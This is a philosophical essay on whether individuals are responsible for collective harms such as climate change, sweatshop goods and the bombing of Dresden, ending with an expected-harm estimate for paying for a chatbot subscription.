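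Sinnott-Armstrong does think that individuals have duties about climate change. If a government neglects an unsafe bridge, a citizen needn't fill in one crack herself, but she should press the government to repair the bridge. Similarly, he would rather people enjoyed their Sunday drives while campaigning to make them illegal. This fits awkwardly with his argument about driving, because one person's letter or vote rarely changes what a government does either.

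Sinnott-Armstrong later defended the result with Ewan Kingston in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018). They claim only that there is no moral requirement to refrain from emitting reasonable amounts of greenhouse gas for fun. They concede that refraining "may well be optimal or virtuous" (quoted in Improbable Research, *'JoyGuzzling'*, 2018), but think that anyone who wants to show more than this must trace extremely complicated causal pathways from single emissions to storms and droughts.

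They also suggest that climate change is an emergent property, meaning one that belongs to the whole stock of greenhouse gas and not to any molecule in it. This may be true, but it does little to excuse the driver, because a property of the whole can still depend on how large the whole is. If enough extra gas causes more deaths from flooding, then adding it one carload at a time must cause those deaths at some point, or at least make them more likely. Kagan argued similarly about the torturers' switches, and his argument is easier to accept for deaths than for unnoticeable pains.

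### One person's share of the total

John Nolt tried to put a number on what one person does. In "How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?" (2011), he estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two people. Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, sets out the two main inputs. Nolt takes an American born in 1960 and estimates that she will have produced one two-billionth of the greenhouse gases contributing to human-made climate change by 2040. He then supposes that climate change will cause two billion people to suffer or die over the next thousand years. Multiplying the two gives

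1/2,000,000,000 × 2,000,000,000 = 1 person.

If the number of victims is four billion, the answer is two.

The first input passes a rough check. Someone who emits 20 tonnes a year for 80 years emits 1,600 tonnes. Two billion times that is 3.2 trillion tonnes, which is close to what humanity will have emitted by 2040 if emissions continue at about the present rate. The second input is much closer to a guess, because nobody knows how well people will adapt over a thousand years.

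Kawall objects to the multiplication itself. Suppose an evil genius makes you choose between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and dividing the same dose among two billion people. The second option is clearly better, because it hurts nobody, or almost nobody. Yet by Nolt's reasoning the two options would be equally bad, since two billion people would each suffer one two-billionth of a death. Kawall thinks an American's emissions are more like the diluted poison, and do harm only in combination with everyone else's.

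But the example leaves out those other people. If two billion poisoners each put one two-billionth of a dose in everybody's cup, everybody would die, and the case would have the same structure as Parfit's Harmless Torturers. Kawall admits that the analogy is imperfect for this reason. He does show, though, that dividing total harm by total emissions gives an average, which can mislead. The driver needs to know how much harm one more tonne does, given all the others. A tonne emitted now does more harm than the average if the first trillion tonnes did little damage and later ones do a great deal, but less if most of the damage is already inevitable.

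John Broome, a philosopher and former professor of economics, thinks the average harm is roughly right. He argued in a 2016 reply to critics, which he summarises in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, that the harm from cumulative emissions is roughly proportional to their quantity. If so, each tonne does about as much harm as any other. But he also needs an argument that a single drive does any harm.

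### Expected harm in an unstable atmosphere

Broome uses the term "individual denialists" for Sinnott-Armstrong and others who accept that humanity's emissions do harm but deny that any one person's do. In 2012 Broome wrote that there is no reason to doubt that every bit of emission is harmful. Vance (2025) quotes and disputes this claim in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*. In *Against Denialism*, Broome (2019) argues more cautiously that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm.

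*Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (Bakshi 2023) reconstructs Broome's argument, which begins with the instability of the atmosphere, before criticising it. Philosophy Now's *Collective Action and Climate Change* explains that the difference between two almost identical weather models might double in a week. If nothing limited it, a difference that doubled every week would grow more than a quadrillion-fold in a year. Broome therefore expects that if someone takes a Sunday drive instead of staying at home, the world's weather will be entirely different a few decades from now. He expects typhoons to form in different places and cholera to break out among different people, so that some people die who would have lived and others live who would have died. Broome concludes that the drive is certain to do some harm or good.

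Broome adds that the drive is about as likely to do good as harm, so the atmosphere's instability alone can't show that the drive is wrong. A walk in the park also disturbs the air, but the drive adds carbon dioxide as well. The weather on a given day decades from now is unpredictable, but the climate, which is weather averaged over a long period, is much more predictable. More carbon dioxide makes the world warmer, and a warmer world is on average worse for people. Because the driver can't know which storms she will cause or prevent, Broome says she should judge the drive by its expected value. He measures the expected harm using the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne.

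Mintz-Woo (2019), in *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, asks the denialists how they can know that an individual causes no climate harm. The question is fair, because we can't show that a drive has no effect on the weather if we can't trace its effects.

Bakshi objects that Broome's argument would also forbid unnecessary breaths, since a person breathes out about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. Climate scientists usually reply that this carbon recently came from plants, which will take it up again. Bakshi thinks Broome can't give that reply, because Broome cares only about expected harm. But expected harm depends on how much carbon dioxide an act adds on balance, so Broome seems able to give it.

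Bakshi's objection to the social cost of carbon is more serious. In one well-known model, economists compare two futures that differ by a billion tonnes of emissions, then divide the difference in damage by a billion. A denialist can accept the result but say that it describes only very large quantities. Budolfson argued the same way about the average effect of buying a chicken, and the reply by Isaacs and his co-authors applies here too. The driver has no reason to think that her emissions do less than their share of the expected harm.

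### Hours and deaths per tonne

In *Utilitarianism and Climate Change*, Broome estimates that emitting one tonne of carbon dioxide shortens people's lives by about four hours in total, on average. He worked backwards from a detailed study of deaths due to climate change that reported its results only in money, and he calls his figure very rough. A typical European emits 560 tonnes in a lifetime, which shortens other people's lives by about three months in total. At $185 a tonne, a recent estimate of the social cost of carbon, the damage is over $100,000. Broome thinks $185 is probably a serious underestimate, partly because it gives less weight to deaths in poor countries and leaves out the small chance that climate change destroys civilisation.

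A Sunday drive that burns ten litres of petrol emits roughly 25 kilograms of carbon dioxide. By Broome's figures, this shortens other people's lives by about six minutes in total, a harm equivalent to a little under $5 of damage.

These numbers depend heavily on what everyone else does. In a 2021 paper, Broome estimated that an average American's emissions take away six or seven years of other people's lives if the world does very little about climate change, but only about half a year if it makes a moderately strong effort. The same emissions could be more than ten times as harmful in the first case as in the second.

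In a 2021 article in *Nature Communications*, Daniel Bressler counted deaths instead of hours, using public health studies to estimate how many more people die as temperatures rise. The Daily Star's *3 Americans create enough emissions to kill one* reports his main result: one premature death for every 4,434 tonnes emitted beyond the 2020 rate, or about what 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes. IFLScience's *The Carbon Emissions of Three Americans Are Enough to Kill One Person* puts the figure per person at 0.29 deaths for an American and 0.04 for a Brazilian, but warns against concluding that each American will kill a third of a person. On the expected-value account, this warning matters less than it seems to, because a 29% chance of causing one death would be bad enough.

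Bressler counts only deaths from heat, as *3 Americans Produce Enough Carbon to Kill One Person Annually* points out. He leaves out deaths from floods and storms, so the true number may be higher. Some estimates are far higher. *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy* puts the eventual toll at about 10% of the future world population, or a billion people. The true number could also be lower than Bressler's if people adapt to heat better than past death rates suggest.

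Bressler's figure and Broome's are hard to compare directly because Bressler counts deaths and Broome counts lost time. At Broome's rate of four hours a tonne, the 4,434 tonnes that Bressler equates with one death would shorten lives by about two years in total. So the two agree if each of Bressler's victims would otherwise have lived for about two more years. If the victims lose ten years each, his estimate is five times as high as Broome's. The uncertainty is large, but both estimates are well above zero.

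### Nefsky's dilemma

Even if a drive does some expected harm, it may not be wrong. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, argues that the expected-value account gives the wrong answer about ordinary people's lives however the calculations turn out. In her example, Ms. Lavish has a big house with an indoor pool, flies away for frequent weekends, and drives her SUV along a scenic highway for fun on most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and gets around mostly on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. She occasionally drives an old Toyota to some woods an hour away to go hiking, and two years ago she flew to Italy. Nefsky thinks a good theory should imply that Lavish is acting wrongly and Green is not.

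The expected harm of a drive may be too small to outweigh the pleasure of it, in which case Lavish is free to drive. Nefsky takes this possibility seriously because of an argument by Budolfson. Suppose that total emissions cross a dangerous threshold during Lavish's drive. If she had stayed at home, other people's emissions would have pushed the total across it an imperceptible moment later. Nefsky doesn't think the instability of the atmosphere changes this, because a tiny difference in timing is as likely to make a storm milder as to make it worse. Nefsky finds one exception, which she considers highly unlikely but possible. If global emissions peaked at exactly the moment they crossed a threshold, nobody else would have pushed them across it soon afterwards, and each drive would have made a difference.

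I think this grants Budolfson too much. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so a drive that emits 25 kilograms makes cumulative emissions reach every later level about 20 microseconds sooner, which brings forward everybody's losses. Suppose that climate change eventually causes people to lose 18 million years of life annually, or about 16 hours for each of ten billion people, and that the losses then stay at that level. If every stage of the rise in losses comes 20 microseconds sooner, people lose another 360 seconds of life in total, or six minutes, the same as on Broome's estimate.

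Emissions may also stop oneday, and the drive's carbon dioxide will then have raised the final total as well as making each level arrive sooner. The drive is unlikely to push that total past a threshold, but, as with the chicken, the harm can be large enough to make up for the small chance. The driver has no equivalent of the sales record that Richard's customers had.

If the expected harm is instead large enough to make Lavish's scenic drive wrong, then, Nefsky argues, Green's drive to the woods is wrong too. We can suppose that both trips emit the same amount and give the same pleasure, and the calculation doesn't include how rarely Green drives. Nefsky finds it implausible that this one trip would be morally wrong, given how little Green emits and how unlikely the trip is to hurt anyone.

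Nefsky considers several replies. One is that Lavish deserves more criticism than Green because she would be doing wrong far more often. That is true, but Nefsky's point is that Green does nothing wrong at all. Another is that Green may enjoy her trips more because they are rare. But Lavish may love her weekly ritual just as much, and Nefsky thinks Green should be free to drive even if she only wants to avoid a two-hour bus journey. A third is that it might help to judge whole lifestyles instead of single trips, but on the standard theory, a pattern of drives can't be wrong unless at least some of the drives in it are.

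Nefsky traces the problem to the theory's form, since it treats every emission as wrong unless there is a good enough reason for it on that occasion. Complicity theories have the same form if they treat each drive as participation in a harmful practice. She instead proposes an imperfect duty, meaning a duty to avoid the harmful kind of act enough of the time. Lavish violates this duty through what she does over the years, even if no single drive is wrong. Green fulfils it and may drive to the woods without a special reason. In one version, each person must keep within a fair share of the emissions the world can sustain. Nefsky prefers to say that someone who drives less makes a little progress towards preventing the harm, even if the outcome would have been the same if she hadn't.

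If such a duty exists, it could still permit one Sunday drive, so Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion that people may emit as much as they like doesn't follow from his example.

The best reply for defenders of expected value is that they can condemn Lavish's way of life without condemning Green's drive. If Green's return trip emits 30 kilograms, it shortens other people's lives by about seven minutes in total, on Broome's figures, and saves her perhaps two hours on the bus. Someone who gives equal weight to her own time and other people's could allow that, though she would have to allow Lavish's scenic drive as well. But if heating Lavish's pool emits five tonnes a year, it shortens other people's lives by about 20 hours, which is hard to justify if she hardly ever swims. Green has already given up emissions of that kind. Defenders of expected value can therefore distinguish between the two women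 by looking at what each gets from the rest of her emissions.

This reply relies on Broome's estimate. If the true harm were ten times as great, Green's trip would take more than an hour from other people's lives, and it might be wrong on this account. But that conclusion would also seem less harsh. Nefsky agrees that if each drive had a fairly high chance of doing substantial harm, it could be reasonable to morally require Green to give it up.

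The reply also lets Green impose a loss on strangers, many of them in poor countries, for her own convenience. Anyone who thinks harming people is worse than failing to help them may reject this. But an imperfect duty also allows it, and gives her less guidance until someone specifies how much is enough.

### What to look for in another case

Nefsky notices that many vegetarians would never buy meat but are comfortable with an occasional flight. She doubts that they have compared the expected harms. She thinks it's more likely that driving feels like an act that almost certainly changes nothing, while buying a chicken doesn't. She leaves open whether the duty not to buy factory-farmed meat is imperfect too.

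The feeling is backwards in one respect, because the driver's effect is more direct. Budolfson could argue that shops and wholesalers absorb a change in demand before it reaches the farm, but a car's exhaust goes straight into the atmosphere. Other ways of contributing to emissions are often less direct. An air passenger buys a seat on a plane that would probably fly without her, so she affects emissions mainly if the airline responds to its sales. Green's flight to Italy is therefore more like buying a chicken than her drive to the woods is, although Nefsky treats the two trips alike. In any new case, it helps to ask who has to make a decision before the contribution does harm, and what they respond to.

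Substitution is weaker here as well. If Glover's scientist turns down the weapons job, someone else takes it, but no particular person will emit the driver's 25 kilograms in her place if she stays at home. The petrol she doesn't buy remains for sale, which lowers the price very slightly and may lead other people to burn some of it. Where a government caps total emissions and companies trade permits, a tonne saved in one place can also free a permit for someone else. So total emissions may fall by less than she saves, but outside a strict cap there is no reason to expect others to cancel her saving completely.

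Climate change does some of its damage gradually, as water tables sink and seas rise, and some of it suddenly, in typhoons and floods. There are so many of these events, spread over so many years and places, that the sudden jumps in harm average out, so researchers can estimate the harm from one tonne of emissions by modelling the effect of a billion tonnes. If a harm had only one threshold, the average over many contributions would be a poor guide to the effect of a single one for anyone with evidence about how far away the threshold was.

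## Bomber crews over Dresden: responsibility through taking part

The replies to Budolfson and Sinnott-Armstrong mostly dispute their claim that one purchase or one drive changes nothing. Christopher Kutz, who gave the example of the picnic, argues instead that a person can be accountable for what a group does even if that person's own act changes nothing. His main example, in his book *Complicity* (2000), is the Allied bombing of Dresden near the end of the Second World War.

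Between 13 and 15 February 1945, more than a thousand British and American heavy bombers attacked Dresden, and the fires they started merged into a firestorm. Kutz counts 8,000 airmen who took part. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a commentary on his book, puts civilian deaths at 35,000, though a commission of historians later put them at no more than 25,000. Kutz regards the bombing as inhumane and militarily worthless, and thinks this was almost certainly clear when the Allies decided on it. Historians disagree about its military value, but his argument requires only that the bombing was wrong.

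The bombing of Dresden involved 8,000 airmen and killed 25,000 people, or about three for each airman. But if one crew had turned back, the city would still have burned, and Kutz (2000), in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, assumes that the result would have been just as bad. He accepts that each crew affected the exact pattern of destruction, but doesn't think such details matter morally. Philosophers call an outcome like this overdetermined, because more people contribute to it than are needed. Every airman could tell the survivors that he made no difference to what they suffered. Kutz points out that if people are accountable only for the effects they produce, and no individual made a difference, then nobody is accountable for the bombing.

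The claim that no crew made a difference is partly assumed for the sake of argument. A real crew dropped several tonnes of bombs, some of which may have killed people the fire would otherwise have spared. A crew that couldn't tell where its bombs would do most damage had reason to expect to add to the deaths. So the case is useful for asking what follows if an airman made no difference, but it is not good evidence that he made none.

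### The Complicity Principle

Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, the basis of a person's accountability is that he intentionally participates in the wrong that others do or the harm they cause. The object of his accountability, or what he is accountable for, is all the wrong or harm they do together, whatever difference he made himself. On this principle, an airman is accountable for the destruction of Dresden and not just for one 8,000th of it. Kutz offers the principle in place of the common-sense view that I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it, and only for that difference.

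An airman can be responsible for taking part in the raid without deserving as much blame as someone who burned the city down alone. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) calls participation a "threshold condition". Anyone who intentionally takes part is accountable in some form, but the form depends on his position and his relation to the victims. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that an airman should regret the raid, remember it, admit his part in it, examine his own conduct, and perhaps work for good relations with Germany after the war. Someone who spent the war at home in Iowa has no such connection to the firestorm.

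The intention Kutz has in mind is quite ordinary. In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Corey Katz (2023) illustrates it with a train journey to Chicago. Unlike three strangers who happen to catch the same train, three friends are travelling together if one looks up the timetable, another buys the tickets and the third drives them to the station. Each friend has roughly the same goal and does something meant to contribute to it.

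On Kutz's account, that is enough for a participatory intention, even if the participant doesn't want the group to succeed. An airman who hates the raid but flies because he fears a dishonourable discharge still knows that the goal is to bomb Dresden and does his part. A participant doesn't have to drop the bombs either, since the people who load them are also doing their part.

### People who act side by side

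Most motorists are more like the strangers on the train. Kutz admits this in *Problematic Accountability* (Kutz 2010), a later chapter of the book's online edition. Polluters do not intentionally take part in a collective act of pollution, so the usual basis for the Complicity Principle is missing. He calls the results of such behaviour "unstructured collective harms".

Kutz proposes a weaker, "quasi-participatory" kind of accountability. Motorists don't plan their emissions together, but they share a way of life that depends on cars, and they can come to see their own driving as part of what their society does. But some of them won't. A motorist who never thinks about other people's driving emits as much as one who does, and it would be odd if she could escape accountability by not thinking about it. Kutz could say that she ought to see herself as part of the group, but he would then have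 to explain why, and the obvious reason is that her exhaust adds to the harm.

Kutz treats facilitators separately, as people who help someone else do wrong without intending to promote the wrong. This seems to describe a shopper better, because her money goes to people who then commit the wrong themselves. Several philosophers have still tried to show that the shopper takes part in a joint project.

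Katz tests their arguments on Carla, who is about to buy a dress from a national chain called Big Box when she learns that child slaves made it. David Schwartz, in *Consuming Choices* (2010), thinks that a buyer like her joins the enterprise of making, marketing and selling clothes, which cannot succeed without customers. Katz replies that Carla just wants a dress. Big Box's workers aim to make a profit by selling things, but Carla doesn't share that aim or buy the dress to advance it.

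Martin (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that consumers of a product form a group whose function is to signal demand for it. As Katz explains her argument, this group affects what producers do, and each buyer becomes complicit by joining it. Martin can therefore distinguish someone who buys a factory-farmed chicken from a vegetarian who splits a restaurant bill with friends who eat meat. Both may send money to the farm, but only the person who buys the chicken joins the group that signals demand for it.

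Katz doubts that Carla is thinking about other customers at all, and I think he is right that this puts her outside Kutz's account. Shoppers can signal demand without any of them meaning to, just as traffic can signal that a road is too narrow. Martin might reply that people can join a group without sharing a goal, but she would then have to explain what makes someone a member. Parfit asked the same question about his groups, and *Participation and Collective Harm* proposes an answer but acknowledges that the question has proved notoriously tricky.

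### Contributing without making a difference

The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that no one can be complicit in a wrong without causally contributing to it. He begins with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a courageous man may have to let lies come into the world, "but not through me". Gardner is puzzled by how a wrong could come into the world through someone who contributed nothing to it. On his view, an accomplice contributes to a wrong by contributing to what the main wrongdoer does. If I lend a burglar my tools and he uses them to break in, I am his accomplice even if he would have got in some other way, but if he leaves them in his van, I have only tried to help.

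So a person can contribute to an outcome that would have happened anyway. Katz makes the same point with a vote. Suppose a measure needs three votes and four people vote for it. No single vote was necessary, but each belongs to a set of three that was enough to pass the measure and would have fallen short without it. All four voters therefore helped to pass the measure under what philosophers and lawyers call the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Similarly, if ten thousand people each hit a man with a rock at the same moment, and ten rocks would have killed him, Katz thinks all ten thousand people helped to cause his death.

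An airman whose bombs fed the fires may have helped destroy Dresden in the same way. The case therefore doesn't show that people can be complicit without causing anything, unless a cause must always make a difference to the outcome. Gardner tends to think Kutz gives up the causal view too quickly.

Gardner also discusses an arms dealer who says, "If I don't do it, somebody else will." The dealer's sales replace equal sales by his rivals, so the total stays the same. Gardner holds that the dealer must still answer for his own sales. He can justify them by the sales he prevented only if he made them for that purpose, which he plainly didn't. This is a good reply to someone defending what he has already done, but it is less useful to Glover's scientist, who is still deciding whether to take the weapons job and wants to know whether refusing it would spare anyone.

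Philosophers disagree about whether a shopper makes a causal contribution. Katz supposes that Big Box would stop selling the dresses if fewer than 10,000 people a year bought one, but that a million do. Carla then belongs to many sets of 10,000 buyers that would be enough to keep the dresses on sale, so by the NESS test she contributes. Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, argues that if one purchase doesn't affect a distant producer's output, it shouldn't affect the producer's profits either, although it may slightly raise the shop's takings.

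Even if Katz is right, the test includes very many people. He accepts that someone who buys only ethically made products from Big Box may also contribute to its wrongs. Budolfson thinks a simple appeal to complicity would condemn nearly all shopping, because oil companies routinely commit abuses and almost everything reaches the shops by lorry. A useful account must distinguish serious complicity from the kind nobody can avoid.

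### How complicit is a customer?

Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their 2013 book, they define it as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to someone else's wrong. People who commit a wrong together are "co-principals", and each bears full responsibility for it. By these definitions, the Dresden crews were probably co-principals rather than accomplices. If so, we could agree with Kutz about the crews without drawing any conclusion about customers.

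*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*R* measures how far the person acted voluntarily, knowing that she was contributing and that the act she contributed to was wrong. *B* is how bad the main wrong is. *C* is the size of her contribution, which depends on how essential it was, how close it was to the wrong in the causal chain, whether she could reverse it, and her part in the planning. *S* is how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but her *R* is zero, so she deserves no blame.

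Suppose, with invented numbers, that Carla knows what she is doing (*R* = 1), that slavery scores 1,000 for badness, and that her contribution is 0.00001. The formula gives her a score of 0.01. Another customer contributes the same amount but hopes the slavery will continue, so she also scores 10 for shared purpose (*S* = 10), which brings her total to 10.01. A small contribution does not reduce the blame for sharing a bad purpose, because the formula adds that blame separately. The formula therefore keeps much of Kutz's concern with intention. But *S* is zero for an ordinary customer, so her score depends on the size of her contribution.

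That contribution need not turn out to be necessary. If two assassins lie in wait and the first kills the target, the second is still complicit, because the first could easily have missed. Lepora and Goodin call the second assassin's part "potentially essential". But according to Katz, they think a contribution shrinks as more people contribute and as more decisions separate it from the wrong. Carla's contribution is minute on both counts. If an ethical dress costs the same, even a very weak reason is enough to settle that she should choose it. If it costs three times as much, and she is buying on a tight budget for her daughter's first day at school, Katz thinks it may not be wrong to buy the one from Big Box.

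### A skin cream and an avocado

Two of Budolfson's examples show what the formula may leave out. One is a cream for a skin condition, whose makers painfully kill innocent people to extract its active ingredient. Each victim provides enough for about 100,000 bottles, and there is no other way to get the ingredient. The other is an avocado that reaches the shop through a supply chain largely controlled by criminals who commit atrocities. Buying the cream seems much worse than buying the avocado, even if the average harm behind each purchase is equal and no single purchase changes how much harm there is.

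On Kutz's account, neither customer takes part in the wrong, because one wants to treat her skin and the other wants lunch. If we relax the account so that every customer counts as a participant, it condemns both. On Gardner's view, the verdict depends on whether the customers contribute, and it is the same for both because we can suppose that they contribute equally or not at all. Lepora and Goodin's formula gives equal scores too, unless we have reason to rate the cream maker's murders worse than the criminals' atrocities.

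The philosopher Julia Driver offers a better way to distinguish them. Driver (2014), also in *Featured Philosop-her*, imagines Rebecca, who cares about sweatshop workers but buys a blouse they made because she believes the chain won't notice one sale. Even supposing, as Driver does, that Rebecca is right about making no difference and doesn't intend to contribute to any harm, most of us would still find the purchase morally questionable. Driver suggests that people should consider how others could reasonably construe their actions, as well as what they intend. Buying the cream is hard to construe as anything but indifference to murder, while buying an avocado can usually be construed in other ways.

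A customer might buy the cream in secret, so nobody would be there to interpret the purchase. Katz, who also thinks a purchase can express disregard for victims, replies that an act can be disrespectful even if no one finds out. That seems right, but buying the cream looks callous because of what the cream is, so we still need to say what makes it different from the avocado.

Budolfson answers that killing is essential to the cream, while the criminals' violence is not essential to the avocado. He measures how essential a harm is by how much the world would have to change for someone to buy the same product without it. Avocados would only need different distributors, whereas cream would need a technology that doesn't exist. The more essential the harm, the stronger the reason not to buy. He contrasts soap that the Nazis made from their victims' bodies with watches they made in an ordinary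 way. Buying either today could not support the regime, yet most people would find buying the soap far worse. But buying the soap may be wrong because it disrespects the dead, which needn't have much to do with complicity.

How essential a harm is also depends on how we describe the product. Farmers can raise chickens without making them suffer much, but perhaps not at supermarket prices. Budolfson partly deals with this by looking at how the producer runs the business. If a factory depends on chaining workers to their sewing machines, he counts the harm as more essential to its clothes than if it only pays very low wages. That would bring factory-farmed chicken closer to the cream, though he leaves such cases to detailed investigation.

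Budolfson also assumes that the purchase has no effect on the harm. If buying avocados does finance the criminals, the shopper has another reason to stop, which might be stronger than any based on the nature of the product. In a footnote, he considers someone who needs one of two creams. Buying the one whose production involves murder would make no difference, but buying its ordinary competitor would add to the harm that its suppliers do. He is inclined to think that she should still buy the ordinary cream, which would mean harming some people to avoid a connection with the murder of others, whom she cannot help.

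### Clean hands

Many people will find that verdict hard to accept, and it illustrates a standing objection to complicity accounts. If someone can be responsible without making a difference, she seems to have a reason to avoid taking part but none to prevent harm. An airman who reports sick before the raid takes no part in it, but another man replaces him and Dresden is still bombed. In the case of meat, *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* similarly argues that appeals to complicity fail to account for the moral importance of reducing animals' suffering.

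Gardner answers that failing to prevent a wrong can be a way of contributing to it. He imagines kidnappers who will torture a hundred people to death unless their captive tortures one. Gardner thinks the captive must do it, and that it would be self-indulgent to care more about one's own wrongs than about other people's. But he adds that we should usually concentrate on our own conduct, because we can control it best.

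Kutz answers that accountability concerns the future as well as the past. Governments, companies and cartels cause many collective harms, and Kutz says the people who take part in these organisations have individual reasons to atone and do better. His account also encourages them to think about what "we" should do. An airman who thinks this way will ask whether the air force should be bombing Dresden, as well as whether he should fly. He could object at the briefing, talk to other crews, or campaign after the war for stricter rules on bombing.

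This is a good answer for someone inside an organisation whose colleagues might listen. It helps a customer less, because she attends no briefings, although she could join other customers in a boycott. It also doesn't tell either of them how much effort the attempt is worth. That depends on how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would prevent, so they also need something like the expected-value account.

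Katz thinks a customer also has reasons to do with integrity, character and respect for the victims. He imagines that Carla joins a campaign against sweatshops but buys the dress anyway. He says she already shows a good deal of concern for the slaves but could show a little more by not buying it. He does not think expressing disregard in this way is clearly wrong, and compares it to giving offence. That seems about the right weight for a reason that doesn't depend on helping anyone.

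A customer applying these accounts can first ask what joint project, if any, she belongs to. A crowdfunding backer pays so that a particular firm will make a product, and may share that aim with other backers, but someone who buys the finished product in a shop usually has no such aim. She can then ask whether she intends the wrong or only foresees it. Nearly all customers only foresee it, so on Kutz's strict account they are not participants, though they may still be contributors. Finally, she can ask whether the wrong is part of the product. If a new law could end the wrong and leave her with much the same product at much the same price, she is closer to the avocado buyer. The answer is less clear when the product is fairly harmless but the firm uses her money to develop something dangerous.

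## Paying for a monthly chatbot subscription

A chatbot subscriber is more like the shopper than the driver, because any danger from her payment depends on how other people decide to spend it. Economists can measure how much farms respond to demand for chicken, but nobody has measured how much demand for chatbots affects the danger from AI. We can still set out the calculation and see which numbers it depends on.

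### Where $20 a month goes

Suppose the schoolteacher pays for ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's $20-a-month plan. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paid consumer and business subscriptions and about 1.2 billion weekly users, as Faisal reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). So roughly one weekly user in twelve pays. OpenAI has not said how many of the subscriptions belong to businesses, or how much revenue the subscriptions bring in. If every subscriber paid $20 a month, the total would be $24 billion a year.

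OpenAI's revenue from all sources was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its annualised revenue, which projects a short period's income over a whole year, was about $50 billion by the end of November, according to the Wall Street Journal, cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI calculates this figure by combining income from active subscriptions with a forecast of what customers will spend on usage. The $50 billion is therefore less certain than the $10 billion, but it is a better guide to the current size of the company the teacher is paying.

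The teacher's $20 first has to cover the computing power that answers her questions. Since December, the Plus plan has included Dots, assistants that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases for her. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an OpenAI executive called such features "compute-heavy", although newer models do the same tasks far more cheaply. Without her, the company would be $12 a month worse off if serving her costs $8, but $10 better off if she keeps her Dots busy all day and costs it $30. Even in the second case, losing a customer might make the company less attractive to investors.

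Whatever is left of the teacher's fee goes into the same pool as investors' money. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, according to Landymore, so it spent about $2.35 for every dollar it took in. Nobody at the company sets aside part of the fee for research, so it is more useful to ask what the company would do differently with slightly less revenue than to ask which dollars paid for the next model.

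The answer may vary between developers. Businesses provided more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that over 11,900 Anthropic customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September. More than 400 people would have to pay $20 a month to match one such customer. OpenAI depends more on consumers. It has not published a comparable split, but it told Forlini that its annualised business revenue doubled in the third quarter.

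Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares on the stock market. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026). The company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It also took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, far more than the money it has left.

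### The expected-harm calculation

If the teacher subscribes for ten years, she pays $2,400. If OpenAI's revenue stays at $50 billion a year, it takes in $500 billion over the same period, and her share is

2,400 ÷ 500,000,000,000 = 4.8 in a billion.

To get from her share of revenue to her share of the danger, we need to know the percentage by which the probability of catastrophe changes when a developer's revenue changes by one per cent. This field has no standard name for that number, so we will call it risk elasticity. If the probability is 10%, one per cent more revenue for OpenAI raises it to 10.1% if the elasticity is 1, but only to 10.001% if the elasticity is 0.01.

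The expected harm of her subscription is then

her share of revenue × risk elasticity × probability of catastrophe × lives lost.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10%, close to the figure Hubinger gave for the next decade, and that the catastrophe kills all 8 billion people alive. With an elasticity of 1, the number of expected deaths is 4.8 in a billion × 1 × 10% × 8 billion, or about 3.8. That is more than Nolt's estimate of the harm from an average American's lifetime emissions. With an elasticity of 0.01, the number is about 0.04, and with an elasticity of 0.0001, it is about 0.0004.

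An elasticity of 1 is almost certainly too high. It would mean that the risk of catastrophe changes in proportion to OpenAI's revenue, yet Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies would carry on if OpenAI closed tomorrow. The elasticity should already allow for this kind of substitution, because it refers to the chance of catastrophe from any source. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that the teacher cancels and buys a rival's chatbot, where her money may have much the same effect. The results below include a case in which this offsets 90% of what she would otherwise achieve, and a case for a reader who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%.

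| Risk elasticity | 10% risk, no switching | 10% risk, switching cancels 90% | 1% risk, no switching | 1% risk, switching cancels 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 deaths | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.00038 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00038 | 0.000038 | 0.000038 | 0.0000038 |

The largest figure is a million times the smallest. The elasticity accounts for a factor of 10,000, and switching accounts for a factor of ten. The public disagreement over whether the risk is 1% or 10% accounts for another factor of ten, so it matters much less to this calculation than the elasticity does.

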